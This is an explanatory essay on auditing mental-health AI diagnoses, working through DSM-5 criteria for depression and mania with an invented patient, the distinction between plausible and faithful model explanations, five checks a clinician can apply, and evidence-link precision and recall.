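# Making a mental health model's output auditable to clinicians

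## What does a mental health model tell a clinician?

A mental health model is software that takes in material about a person, such as an interview transcript, clinic notes or the person's own messages, and returns a statement about that person's mental state. The statement may be a diagnosis, a risk level, a symptom rating or a summary. People build such software for psychiatry because so much of the evidence in psychiatry is language. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compares psychiatrists, who turn a conversation into a report that informs the diagnosis, with radiologists, who do the same with a scan.

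Research on these systems has grown quickly, though little of it comes from live use. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Twenty-nine dealt with screening and diagnosis, 14 with support for clinical decisions and six with documentation and monitoring; the rest covered treatment support and patient education and engagement. Only seven collected data as events unfolded, while 37 used written case descriptions or simulations. Leung and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support routine unsupervised use. A clinician therefore has to check the output, and what there is to check varies considerably with the kind of output.

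### Labels, scores, ratings and summaries

The simplest output is a diagnosis. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several language models on this task, using 9,923 inpatient records. A model's *label* is the category or score it assigns, such as "major depressive disorder".

Two numbers usually describe how good such labels are. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears. For GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, Leung and colleagues pooled the comparable studies and found a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.77 across a mix of depression, anxiety, trauma and suicide-risk outcomes. The 95% prediction interval for sensitivity, the range in which a new study's result would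 probably fall, ran from 0.02 to 1.00, nearly the full possible range. Accuracy also depends on the model, and a label alone doesn't show how accurate the model behind it is. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* cites an experiment in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had to identify major depression from written vignettes, with accuracy that ranged from near chance to near perfect.

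A risk score is a number indicating how likely something is to happen. *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry* (Chen, Schultebraucks and Wu, 2026) describes a model that predicted suicide attempts among 1,818 patients after a visit to an emergency department. The model combined patients' own reports, health records and clinicians' assessments, and reached an AUC of about 0.77 for attempts within a month. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who later attempts suicide has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model did better than clinicians alone.

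A model that ranks patients well can still be wrong about an individual patient. Zhou and Geng (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety* that when an outcome is rare, even a model with good discrimination can raise many false alarms. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 20 of 1,000 patients will attempt suicide and that a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80. It flags 16 of the 20, but also 196 of the other 980. Of the 212 patients it marks "high risk", fewer than 8 in 100 will attempt suicide. That risk is much lower than the label suggests, so the clinician needs to know why the model flagged this particular patient.

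Symptom ratings stay closer to what the patient said. For *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people to record an audio diary of about a minute each day for two weeks. They had six language models score the diaries for a wide range of symptoms. Other systems estimate the score a person would get on a standard questionnaire. Zhou and Geng mention one that estimates depression and anxiety scores from the spontaneous writing of Chinese adolescents.

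Lenz and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison with clinicians. Ten language models read the transcripts of three simulated interviews and rated 100 symptom items as present, absent or not assessable. A panel of three experts supplied the reference answers, and 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, rated videos of the same interviews. The two best models agreed with the panel on 72% of items, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians, though three acted interviews are limited evidence for any general claim. Nine of the items, such as blunted emotional expression and motor restlessness, require watching the patient. GPT-5.1, the model the researchers chose for close analysis, marked these "not assessable" 63% of the time, which is reasonable for a system that has only a transcript. It also gave that answer more often than the clinicians did on items that could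 be judged from the transcript.

A summary of an interview can affect the diagnosis through what it omits, even though it seems like the most harmless output. It contains no number and often no diagnosis, and documentation and monitoring are the only areas where Leung and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate rather than low. But if the summary leaves out one sentence about a week without sleep, that omission may determine the diagnosis, and a reader who has only the summary cannot tell that anything is missing.

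### Classifiers and language models

Two kinds of system produce these outputs. A classifier learns from cases that already carry a label. In the simplest common form, logistic regression, the program multiplies each input (age, say, or a questionnaire total) by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a sum z, and converts z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

During training, the program adjusts the weights until p tends to be high for the cases that clinicians labelled as ill and low for the rest. A threshold then turns p into a label. Deep neural networks stack many layers of weighted sums with further transformations between them. This helps with brain scans and recordings but makes the model much harder to interpret. Both kinds of model learn to reproduce the labels in their training data, including the mistakes, and Chen and colleagues count poor labelling among the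 main sources of bias in the field. The output is only a number or a category, so giving the clinician reasons for it requires an additional method.

A large language model is also a neural network, but developers train it on very large amounts of text, and it produces text one fragment at a time. When asked for a diagnosis, it can write the diagnosis and a paragraph of reasons. Reasoning that a model writes out with its answer is called a *rationale*, or chain of thought. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate extra reasoning text of this kind to guide the answer or to check it afterwards.

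Some systems organise the reasons for a diagnosis so that a clinician can review them. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, built one from two language-model programs. The first interviews the person and can look things up in a diagnostic manual. The second reads the transcript and writes a report for an expert, ranking several diagnoses and listing the supporting, conflicting and missing evidence. This gives a reviewer far more to check than a single label would. However, the report is not a reliable account of how the program reached its diagnoses, because the language model also generates the reasons and can write convincing ones for a wrong diagnosis.

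### How a clinician reaches a diagnosis

These outputs are easier to judge if we know what the clinician would have done without them. The clinician starts by observing the patient and taking a history, which is the patient's account of the symptoms, their course and their setting. *Depressive Disorders* (Coryell, 2023), a chapter of a medical reference manual, lists what a clinician may notice in a depressed patient, whatever the patient reports: a slumped posture, poor eye contact, little movement, and a soft, monotonous voice. From the history and observation, the clinician draws *findings*. A finding is a single clinical fact, such as "wakes at 4 am", and does not yet commit the clinician to a diagnosis.

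The clinician then compares the findings with *criteria*, the conditions that a diagnostic manual sets for each diagnosis. The two main manuals are the DSM-5, from the American Psychiatric Association, and the ICD-11, from the World Health Organization. Meeting the symptom criteria is not enough for a diagnosis, because an underactive thyroid, Parkinson's disease, alcohol, and medicines such as corticosteroids can produce the same symptoms. The clinician has to exclude such causes and weigh the psychiatric alternatives. The set of diagnoses that could explain the findings, with the evidence for and against each, is the *differential diagnosis*. For depression, Coryell includes grief, bipolar disorder, anxiety disorders and early dementia. Screening questionnaires help to find people who need further assessment, but they are not enough to make a diagnosis.

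Laboratory tests can settle a diagnosis in much of medicine, but they rarely do here. According to Coryell, no laboratory finding is specific to depressive disorders, and doctors order tests (a blood count, thyroid hormone, vitamin B12, folate, electrolytes) to rule out physical causes. A normal thyroid result, for example, rules out one alternative explanation but leaves the others possible.

Researchers have looked hard for something better. Chen and colleagues describe an attempt to find a signature of major depression in many kinds of brain image from 1,801 patients. The classifier was about 62% accurate, which is better than chance but far too low for a clinic to rely on alone. This is partly because results change with how researchers process the data, and because age, sex and income confound them. A deeper problem is that the manual defines depression by its symptoms, and its cause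 is unknown, so a test would have to detect a category that wasn't based on a single biological process. Even a real difference between groups may not help a clinician assess one person. For this reason, Zhou and Geng consider brain imaging and other biological markers in adolescents unready for decisions about individuals.

Lenz and colleagues object that existing applications often go straight from text to diagnosis without first recording symptoms systematically, as a clinician would. This makes the diagnosis harder to check, because findings such as symptoms are what a second clinician can most easily confirm or dispute.

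### The DSM-5 rule for major depressive disorder

The manual states its rule for depression precisely enough to work through by hand. In the wording that UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints, a person must have at least five of nine symptoms during the same two-week period, as a change from how they functioned before:

- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
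- a marked change in weight or appetite
- insomnia or excessive sleep
- agitation or slowing that other people can observe
- fatigue or loss of energy
- feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
- poor concentration or indecision
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

At least one of the five symptoms must be depressed mood or loss of interest, and most of the nine count only if they occur nearly every day. The diagnosis also requires that the symptoms cause significant distress or impairment, that they are not due to a substance or another medical condition, that a psychotic disorder does not explain the episode better, and that the person has never had a manic or hypomanic episode.

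Patients who meet the symptom count can be very different, because, as *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* observes, many combinations of symptoms receive the same label. There are 256 ways to choose five or more symptoms from nine, but 29 of them include neither depressed mood nor loss of interest, at least one of which is required. That leaves 227 combinations. Two patients with five symptoms each may have only one in common.

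*Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* (Muhammad, 2026) defines a manic episode as a period of abnormally elevated, expansive or irritable mood and abnormally high activity or energy. It lasts at least a week, or any length of time if the person goes into hospital. The person must also have at least three further symptoms, or four if the mood is only irritable, such as a reduced need for sleep, unusual talkativeness, racing thoughts or reckless behaviour. The episode must cause impairment, lead to hospital care or include psychosis. Hypomania has similar symptoms but needs to last only four consecutive days and does not cause marked impairment. One manic episode is enough for a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder, while bipolar II disorder requires a hypomanic episode and a major depressive episode, with no history of mania. According to *Bipolar disorders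 in ICD-11*, the ICD-11 now defines mania in almost the same way as the DSM-5, but requires "several" symptoms instead of three.

The DSM-5 criteria are explicit enough to use for testing language models. *MentalBench* (2026) encodes the criteria for 23 disorders and the rules for telling them apart, then uses them to generate 24,750 synthetic cases that vary in completeness and ambiguity. *MentalBench* raises doubts about the reliability of language models as support for psychiatric decisions.

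### An invented patient

A hypothetical patient makes eight statements in an interview. A model processes the transcript and returns the label "major depressive disorder".

| No. | Statement | Where it bears on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I have felt low nearly every day for five weeks." | Depressed mood |
| 2 | "I have no interest in anything." | Loss of interest or pleasure |
| 3 | "I wake at 4 am." | Insomnia |
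| 4 | "I am tired all day." | Fatigue |
| 5 | "I cannot follow a page of a book." | Poor concentration |
| 6 | "My father died seven weeks ago." | Grief |
| 7 | "Last spring I needed only three hours' sleep for eight days. I talked non-stop and spent my savings." | Past mania or hypomania |
| 8 | "Nobody has ever tested my thyroid." | Medical cause |

Statements 1 to 5 describe five symptoms. The rule requires at least one of two particular symptoms, and both are among the five. The reported duration is five weeks, and the rule requires two. So the patient meets the symptom count, provided that statements 2 to 5 describe the same weeks as statement 1 and hold nearly every day, which is the natural reading. Five is the minimum, and the transcript contains nothing about appetite, guilt, visible slowing or thoughts of death. If a clinician rejected any one of the five findings, the count would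 drop to four and the label would no longer apply.

Statement 8 describes a gap in the evidence. An underactive thyroid often causes symptoms of depression, and the patient has not had the blood test that Coryell recommends for every such patient. The missing test is no reason to think that the patient has thyroid disease.

Statement 6 is harder to classify. The low mood began about two weeks after the death. Coryell describes ordinary grief as bad feelings that come in waves around reminders of the loss, with better moments in between. This patient reports low mood nearly every day and no interest in anything, and a bereavement can also set off a true depressive episode. The diagnostic manual's rule for such cases has changed. SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Major Depressive Episode/Disorder Comparison* (2016), a table from the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health, gives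 the older rule that, after the loss of a loved one, symptoms had to last more than two months or include certain signs of severity, such as marked impairment or suicidal thoughts. At seven weeks, with none of those signs in the transcript, the label would not have applied under the DSM-IV. The DSM-5 leaves the matter to clinical judgement. Prolonged grief disorder, a separate diagnosis, does not apply before a year has passed.

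Statement 7 may rule out the label. Eight days is longer than the week that mania requires, and the short sleep, constant talking and spending match three of its symptoms, which is the minimum. But the patient has not said whether her mood was elated or irritable, or whether she had unusual energy, and mania requires both a change in mood and a rise in energy or activity. If her mood was only irritable, she would need a fourth symptom. It also matters whether she had taken anything, because the exclusion does not count episodes caused by a substance or a medical condition. A clinician could settle most of this with a few questions. If the answers point to mania, the diagnosis changes from major depressive disorder to bipolar I disorder; if they point to hypomania and the present depression is confirmed, it changes to bipolar II.

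The mistake is common, and it affects treatment. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, cites a US survey in which 69% of people with bipolar disorder had been misdiagnosed at some point, most often with depression without mania. Muhammad warns that this misdiagnosis can lead to antidepressant-induced mania. A clinician who sees only "major depressive disorder" cannot tell whether the model's output accounts for last spring.

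## What does it mean to audit an output rather than explain the model?

A clinician who audits an output checks its grounds against what the patient said. An output is *auditable* if a clinician can check those grounds, dispute them and reconstruct them later. Explaining the model is a different job, although people use the word "explainable" for both. Three questions about the invented patient's label, "major depressive disorder", keep the two jobs apart:

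1. Does the patient's evidence justify the label?
2. What in the input moved the model to give it?
3. What computation inside the model produced it?

### Three answers for one patient

Anyone with the transcript and the manual can answer the first question without examining the model. The answer is "not yet", because although the patient meets the symptom count, statement 7, about last spring, may describe an episode that rules the label out. Until someone asks her about it, the transcript supports only the weaker claim that she seems to be depressed.

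The transcript isn't enough to answer the second question. That takes an *ablation test*, in which a tester removes an item from the input, runs the model again and checks whether the output changes. This patient suits such a test because she only just meets the DSM-5 symptom count. Without statement 3 she would fall below it, so a model that still gives the label after the tester deletes that statement isn't counting symptoms the way the manual does. Statement 7 should matter too, because nothing else in the transcript points to bipolar disorder, and the label is much easier to defend without it. If the model gives the same confident label with and without statement 7, the most important sentence in the interview had no visible effect on the output.

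The answer to the third question is short for a logistic regression, consisting of a list of weights and one formula. For a language model, the answer lies in the *model internals*, the parameters and intermediate values the model uses to turn input into output. Researchers have techniques for reading parts of these, but nobody can write out the whole computation behind a large model's diagnosis in a form a clinician could follow.

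The answers can disagree. Suppose the clinician learns that corticosteroids caused last spring's episode, that the thyroid test is normal, and that the present symptoms go beyond grief. Major depressive disorder is then a sound diagnosis. But suppose the model gave that label because of statement 6, since people in its training data who mentioned a recent death had usually been diagnosed with depression. The label is right for this patient, but the model reached it by a shortcut. It may give the same label to a bereaved person who is sad in waves and otherwise well.

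Conversely, a program can be fully understood and still give an unjustified output. Anyone could read a ten-line program that applies only the DSM-5 symptom count, but it has no line about past mania, so it labels the invented patient too early. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives a starker example, in which completely understanding an algorithm is a reason to distrust it. The algorithm allocates donated organs and is simple, open and fair in every respect, except that it reduces the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car.

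Babic and colleagues connect this to a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which justify the act. They compare the reviewer of an algorithm to an appeals judge, who looks for errors and asks whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to find out what truly motivated the trial judge. The comparison fits an audit of a diagnosis fairly well, except that an appeals court usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them, whereas a clinician can go back and ask the patient.

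### Plausible and faithful explanations

A language model will usually give reasons with its label, and those reasons look like an answer to the second question. Whether they answer it depends on a distinction that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws for language software in general. A *plausible explanation* is one that a reader finds convincing, while a *faithful explanation* correctly describes what produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

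In the shortcut example, the model writes that it diagnosed major depressive disorder because the patient reports low mood, loss of interest, early waking, fatigue and poor concentration. Every item is in the transcript, and most psychiatrists would find the explanation convincing, but it is unfaithful if statement 6 drove the label. The faithful explanation would be "she mentioned a death". A clinician would want to see that explanation because no psychiatrist would accept it as sufficient grounds for the diagnosis.

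Jacovi and Goldberg say the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation is the model's reasoning. They say such explanations can arise when developers train a separate component on human-written explanations to produce text that accompanies the model's decisions. The training rewards text that resembles a human explanation but doesn't tie the text to the decision.

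A panel of psychiatrists cannot certify an explanation as faithful by reading it. They can judge only whether it is plausible, because if they already knew how the model worked they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's reasoning.

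This is awkward for medicine, which has long graded reasoning by reading written accounts of it. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the instruments that teachers use to score trainees' notes and case presentations. These instruments generally treat what a trainee writes as a meaningful account of the trainee's thinking. That assumption was already somewhat doubtful for humans, and Jiang and colleagues find it much more doubtful for language models. They therefore treat such scores as measures of *expressed* reasoning, meaning the reasoning shown in the response.

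Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as erasing the passages that the explanation ranks as most relevant to see whether the decision changes, or keeping only those passages to see whether it stays the same. Both results are harder to interpret when parts of the input depend on each other, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that word-highlighting explanations usually assume the parts are independent. That assumption fails for psychiatric criteria. Early waking is decisive for a patient with four other symptoms but redundant for a patient with seven others, and a sentence about a past manic episode changes which diagnosis the depressive symptoms support.

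Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation approximates the model's process and leaves something out, so the two will diverge on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. In a clinic, that would mean testing the explanations separately on hard transcripts, such as those that mention a past episode of high energy.

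### TIFU and the case for understandable models in psychiatry

The TIFU framework (Transparency and Interpretability For Understandability) is an attempt to replace the word "explainable" in psychiatry with something more exact. Its developers searched for papers on explainable AI in mental health from 2018 to April 2022 and found 25, of which 15 were original research. Few of these defined the term for their own application, and the researchers mostly treated the technique they had used as the definition.

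TIFU divides a model into two stages:

y = g(f(x))

Here x is the input, f turns it into features, g turns the features into a result, and y is the output. The model is *transparent* if the inputs and features correspond to how people understand them, or if the relationships between them have a clinical meaning. It is *interpretable* if someone can describe the calculation in g so that the output makes sense as a transformation of the inputs, if the parameters of g have a clinical meaning, or if the presentation lets a user explore how outputs change with inputs. An *understandable* model is both transparent and interpretable.

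Logistic regression passes easily. Suppose an input is 1 if the patient wakes early and 0 if not, and the model gives it a weight of 0.7. Early waking then multiplies the odds of the diagnosis by e^0.7, or about 2, with everything else equal. A clinician can compare that figure with experience and object to it. A deep network that works directly on raw brain scans fails on both counts. The TIFU paper is more favourable to a design that first scores how abnormal each anatomical region looks, because a clinician can at least read the scores.

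They recommend a similar division wherever the raw data are too complex for a simple model: an opaque model only produces readable features, and an interpretable model draws the conclusion from them. For an interview, a language model would extract findings such as "wakes at 4 am", and an explicit rule would compare them with the criteria. The clinician could inspect everything after the extraction, though the extraction itself would still need checking against the transcript. If the extracted findings omit something that matters, such as the order of events, the rule cannot recover it.

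Why should psychiatry need this more than other fields? The TIFU argument is that symptoms, disorders and causes in psychiatry are related only by probabilities. One disorder produces many combinations of symptoms, one symptom occurs in many disorders, and the biological causes are tentative. Diagnosis is then a search for the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence, which Bayes' theorem expresses as

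Pr(D | S) ∝ Pr(S | D) × Pr(D)

where D is a diagnosis and S the patient's signs and symptoms. The invented patient shows what the formula implies. Say, with made-up numbers, that among patients with her depressive symptoms there are four with major depressive disorder for every one with bipolar disorder. Statements 1 to 5 are about equally likely under either diagnosis, so they leave the odds at 4 to 1. Say also that 60% of the bipolar patients would report something like statement 7, against 3% of the others. That statement is 20 times as likely under bipolar disorder, and the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of bipolar disorder. A report that cited only statements 1 to 5 would contain nothing false and would leave out the one item that separates the two diagnoses.

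This is a good argument for showing the clinician the competing diagnoses, but a weaker one for exposing the computation, because the clinician can do the comparison above without knowing anything about the model. TIFU also combines two of the three questions, since its third condition for interpretability concerns how the model behaves when the input changes and the other two concern the computation itself. Other writers define the terms differently. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review, defines interpretability as how clear a model's inner workings are, and explainability as whether physicians can understand the explanations. A hospital that buys an "interpretable" product should therefore ask what the vendor means by the term.

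### Five checks for an auditable output

An audit needs more specific checks than a general demand for transparency provides. Four come from tracing the label back to the patient's words, and a fifth comes from asking what caused the model to produce that label.

1. The source passage exists. Each claim in the output carries an *evidence link*, a pointer to the exact passage on which it rests. If the report for the invented patient cited a remark about wanting to die, this check would fail, because she made none.

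2. The passage supports the finding. Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, list the usual ways in which software misreads a genuine passage, among them confusing "patient denies chest pain" with "patient reports chest pain" and attaching a fact to the wrong person. Psychiatry adds subtler traps. A model might cite "I needed only three hours' sleep" as evidence of insomnia. The quotation is accurate, but needing little sleep is a symptom of mania, and insomnia means wanting sleep and not getting it.

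3. The findings meet the criteria. Besides the symptom count, the manual's other conditions must hold. One is easy to overlook here: the patient has not described directly how her symptoms affect her life, so a report that marks the criterion of distress or impairment as met should show why.

4. The output shows the evidence against the label and the rival diagnoses. For this patient that means her father's death, last spring's episode and the missing thyroid test, with grief, bipolar disorder and thyroid disease beside them.

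5. The stated grounds did move the output. If the report rests the label on five symptoms, then removing one of them should change the label or at least weaken it.

The first three checks together test *traceability*, which means that a reader can follow each step between the input and the label back to its source. A report can be fully traceable and still fail the fourth check, because its links lead only to passages it cites, and a clinician who follows a link to statement 3 won't find statement 7 that way. The fourth check therefore requires either a system that looks for contrary evidence or a clinician who reads the whole transcript.

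The checks also differ in who can do them. A program can do the first by searching the transcript for the quoted words. The second, third and fourth need clinical judgement, though software can prepare the material. They matter because a fluent summary can do harm without inventing anything. Jiang and colleagues cite a test on 1,200 clinical documents in which models preserved the original degree of diagnostic uncertainty in fewer than half of cases, sometimes turning a "possible" finding into a definite one. The fifth check requires running the model again, often many times. A clinician with a patient waiting can't do that, but a developer or hospital can do it on test cases before anyone relies on the tool.

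An output can pass the first four checks and fail the fifth. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model can be complete and correct even though its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. They cite an experiment on multiple-choice medical questions in which removing a written reasoning step changed the answer only about a tenth of the time. Such an output may still be useful for the patient, because the clinician has confirmed the evidence independently. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) similarly argues that an explanation produced after the fact, even one that does not replicate the model's reasoning, can help clinicians justify their decisions and can make the clinician and the software more accurate together.

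That defence holds for a single decision that the clinician has checked, but it gives little indication of how the tool will behave with other patients. If the model actually relied on a shortcut, good stated reasons in this case don't indicate that it will get the next one right. The first four checks therefore mainly help assess the label, and the fifth helps assess how far anyone should rely on the model that produced it.

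None of the five checks requires knowing how the model computed the label. Knowing this might offer another way to do the fifth check, and it may help developers find faults, but a clinician can accept or reject this label without it. American device rules similarly distinguish software by whether a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

### Is validated accuracy enough?

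Some critics think explanation is the wrong priority. They argue that patients need tools that work, and that testing is how to find out whether they do. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) disagree with this view, which they include among seven criticisms of explainable AI in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

The critics point out that medicine often relies on treatments it can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and the action of lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. Babic and colleagues give paracetamol as another example. People trust these drugs because of trials and the institutions that oversee them. Plausible explanations, meanwhile, have misled doctors badly. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast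 cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Clinicians' own judgement is also partly opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often cannot say exactly what the adjustment is based on.

If that is how medicine works, a rule that favours explainable models over more accurate ones will harm patients whose illness the weaker model misses. It may also encourage people to read causes into a model that contains only associations. A well-known neural network for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Many people take the case as proof that doctors must be able to see inside a model. The critics answer that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake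 would be to use it to decide who needs care. They would approve a model only for the specific task on which it has been validated, test it prospectively against current practice, and keep measuring its accuracy after deployment.

According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanation techniques can be useful for examining a model in general but not for judging a single prediction. Users too often cannot tell whether an individual explanation is sensible, and they fall back on unsupported intuition.

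Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to images. When software highlights part of a scan, nobody knows whether the model recognises the kidney there or something else. A body-mass index or a glucose value in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason. A patient's statement is more like a glucose value than a group of pixels. But a clinician who understands the highlighted sentence still doesn't know whether the model used it for the reason the clinician would. Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy. They argue that thorough evaluation should be the default, and that explanation can help by exposing implausible models before anyone pays for a trial.

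Validation also has a gap, because a model that is accurate overall may be wrong for patients like the invented one. Suppose a model labels 1,000 people with major depressive disorder, and 50 of them have had a manic episode. The label is wrong for all 50 and right for 900 of the other 950, so it is correct for 90% of people overall but for none of those who have had a manic episode. The critics can rightly answer that researchers should report results for such groups separately. But no study will have enough patients who are recently bereaved, have never had a thyroid test and describe eight ambiguous days last spring. The clinician has to notice that this patient may be an exception, and she needs to see statement 7 to do so.

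Validation also requires a correct answer to compare the model's output with. A risk score often has one, since a patient either attempts suicide within a month or does not, but researchers can usually check a psychiatric diagnosis only against another clinician's opinion. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of the debate, counts the possible lack of a ground truth that all professionals accept as an argument against explainability, because it raises the demands on an explanation. This lack seems to weaken the case for relying on validation at least as much. The survey mentioned earlier found that clinicians often mistake bipolar disorder for depression. If researchers validated a model against such diagnoses, it would score better by repeating the mistake than by giving weight to statement 7.

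So the critics are persuasive about the third question but much less so about the first. A clinician can use a well-tested model without knowing its internal computation, just as she prescribes lithium without knowing its mechanism, but a validation figure cannot replace the evidence about her own patient. How much that matters depends on whether a clinician reviews the output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* examines the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks explainability.

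## How can a label be traced to what the patient said?

The software produces a label by turning the patient's statements into findings, matching the findings to criteria and applying a rule. A clinician can trace the label back to those statements only if the software has kept an evidence link at each step. Different systems create these links before, during or after writing the answer, and the timing affects how much a link can prove.

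### From transcript to record

The software first splits the input into passages and numbers them, so that it can refer to each one. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes a competition for systems that answer patients' questions from their hospital records. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), an entrant's report from the next round, explains that the notes come as numbered sentences so that a system can cite them by number.

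A single sentence from an interview is often too little to cite on its own. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) presents a system that scores depression interviews and gives each question and its answer a single number. One answer it cites begins "Yes. That's one thing I've been diagnosed with", which can't be interpreted without the question. Similarly, if the software splits the invented patient's statement 7 into sentences, "I talked non-stop and spent my savings" loses "last spring" and could be read as describing this week. In a recording, the address is a stretch of time. In *EDA*, Fu, Shang and colleagues (2026) cut video and audio into three-second windows and merge neighbouring windows that show the same behaviour.

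Next, the software extracts findings. For each one, it should keep the passage number, the patient's exact words and a standard term. For example, "I wake at 4 am" and "I'm up long before the alarm" both become early waking. Sugihara and colleagues call this conversion to a standard term term normalisation. The patient's words have to stay beside the standard term so that clinicians can see when the conversion is wrong.

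Each finding also needs a note of whether the speaker affirms or denies it, when it applied, and whom it concerns. Fu and colleagues built a system that separates a person's current experience from past history, denials, remarks about other people and general talk. If the patient had said "my father was low for years", for example, the note would attribute the low mood to the father. Searching for "no" and "not" is a poor way to detect denials. Statements 2 and 5 both contain a negative ("no interest", "cannot follow") but report symptoms, so the search would discard two of the five findings, including one of the two core symptoms.

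The software then matches findings to criteria. Language models do this badly when they have to recall the relevant rule. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 365 laboratory reports without stating the clinical problem. On average, the models earned 77% of the available points for picking out the relevant patient information, but only 17% for stating the rule that applied and naming a source for it. The material was in Chinese and did not concern psychiatry. A depression tool can also avoid most of the difficulty, because the developer can give the model the nine criteria.

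Applying the rule then only requires counting, and the last step is to store everything. *HiMA-MDD* shows a stored entry for one questionnaire item, with a score, the passage numbers, the quoted words and a short reason. Zhao and colleagues also record the version of each source text they link to. Clinics should do the same, since a link to statement 3 is unreliable if someone has since edited the transcript. The record should also distinguish "absent" from "not examined". Fu and colleagues log missing video and failed tracking separately from the absence of a behaviour. Similarly, an interview record should distinguish a patient who says her appetite is normal from one whom nobody asked about it.

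The chain produces this record for statements 1 to 5 of the invented case. All five findings are affirmed, current and about the patient herself.

| Passage | Patient's words | Finding | Duration and frequency | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "low nearly every day for five weeks" | Low mood | Five weeks, nearly every day | Depressed mood |
| 2 | "no interest in anything" | Loss of interest | Not stated | Loss of interest or pleasure |
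| 3 | "I wake at 4 am" | Early waking | Not stated | Insomnia |
| 4 | "tired all day" | Fatigue | Not stated | Fatigue or loss of energy |
| 5 | "cannot follow a page of a book" | Poor concentration | Not stated | Poor concentration or indecision |

These findings meet the symptom count, and the output is "major depressive disorder". Four rows have "not stated" in the duration column because entering "five weeks" there would record four facts that the patient never gave.

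Every link in the record is correct, and a clinician who follows all five gets the same count. But if the software never extracted statement 7, the record misleads her because it contains nothing about last spring's episode.

### Precision and recall

Two measures separate these kinds of error:

precision = correct links in the record / all links in the record

recall = correct links in the record / all links the record should contain

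All eight statements are relevant to the diagnosis. The record has five links, all correct, so its precision is 5/5, or 1, and its recall is 5/8, or 0.63. Researchers often combine the two into one figure, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.77 here. A clinician can check precision by following the links, but checking recall requires reading the whole transcript, which the software was meant to make unnecessary.

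A recall figure also depends on what the experts put in the reference set. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes a competition that compares a system's citations with sentences that experts marked as evidence. A lenient version of the score also accepts supplementary sentences. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a task from the following year in which a system must find the smallest set of sentences that supports an answer. That is sensible for answering a question, but for a diagnosis the reference set depends on how the question is worded. If the question is "What supports major depressive disorder?", statements 1 to 5 are the whole reference set and the record above has perfect recall. Statement 7 counts as missing only if the question is which diagnosis fits.

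Neither measure accounts for how much an omission matters. A record that misses only statement 5 and a record that misses only statement 7 both have a recall of 7/8. Leaving out statement 5 drops the symptom count to four, so the clinician can see that the label doesn't follow. If statement 7 is missing instead, the count still supports the label, and nothing prompts the clinician to look further.

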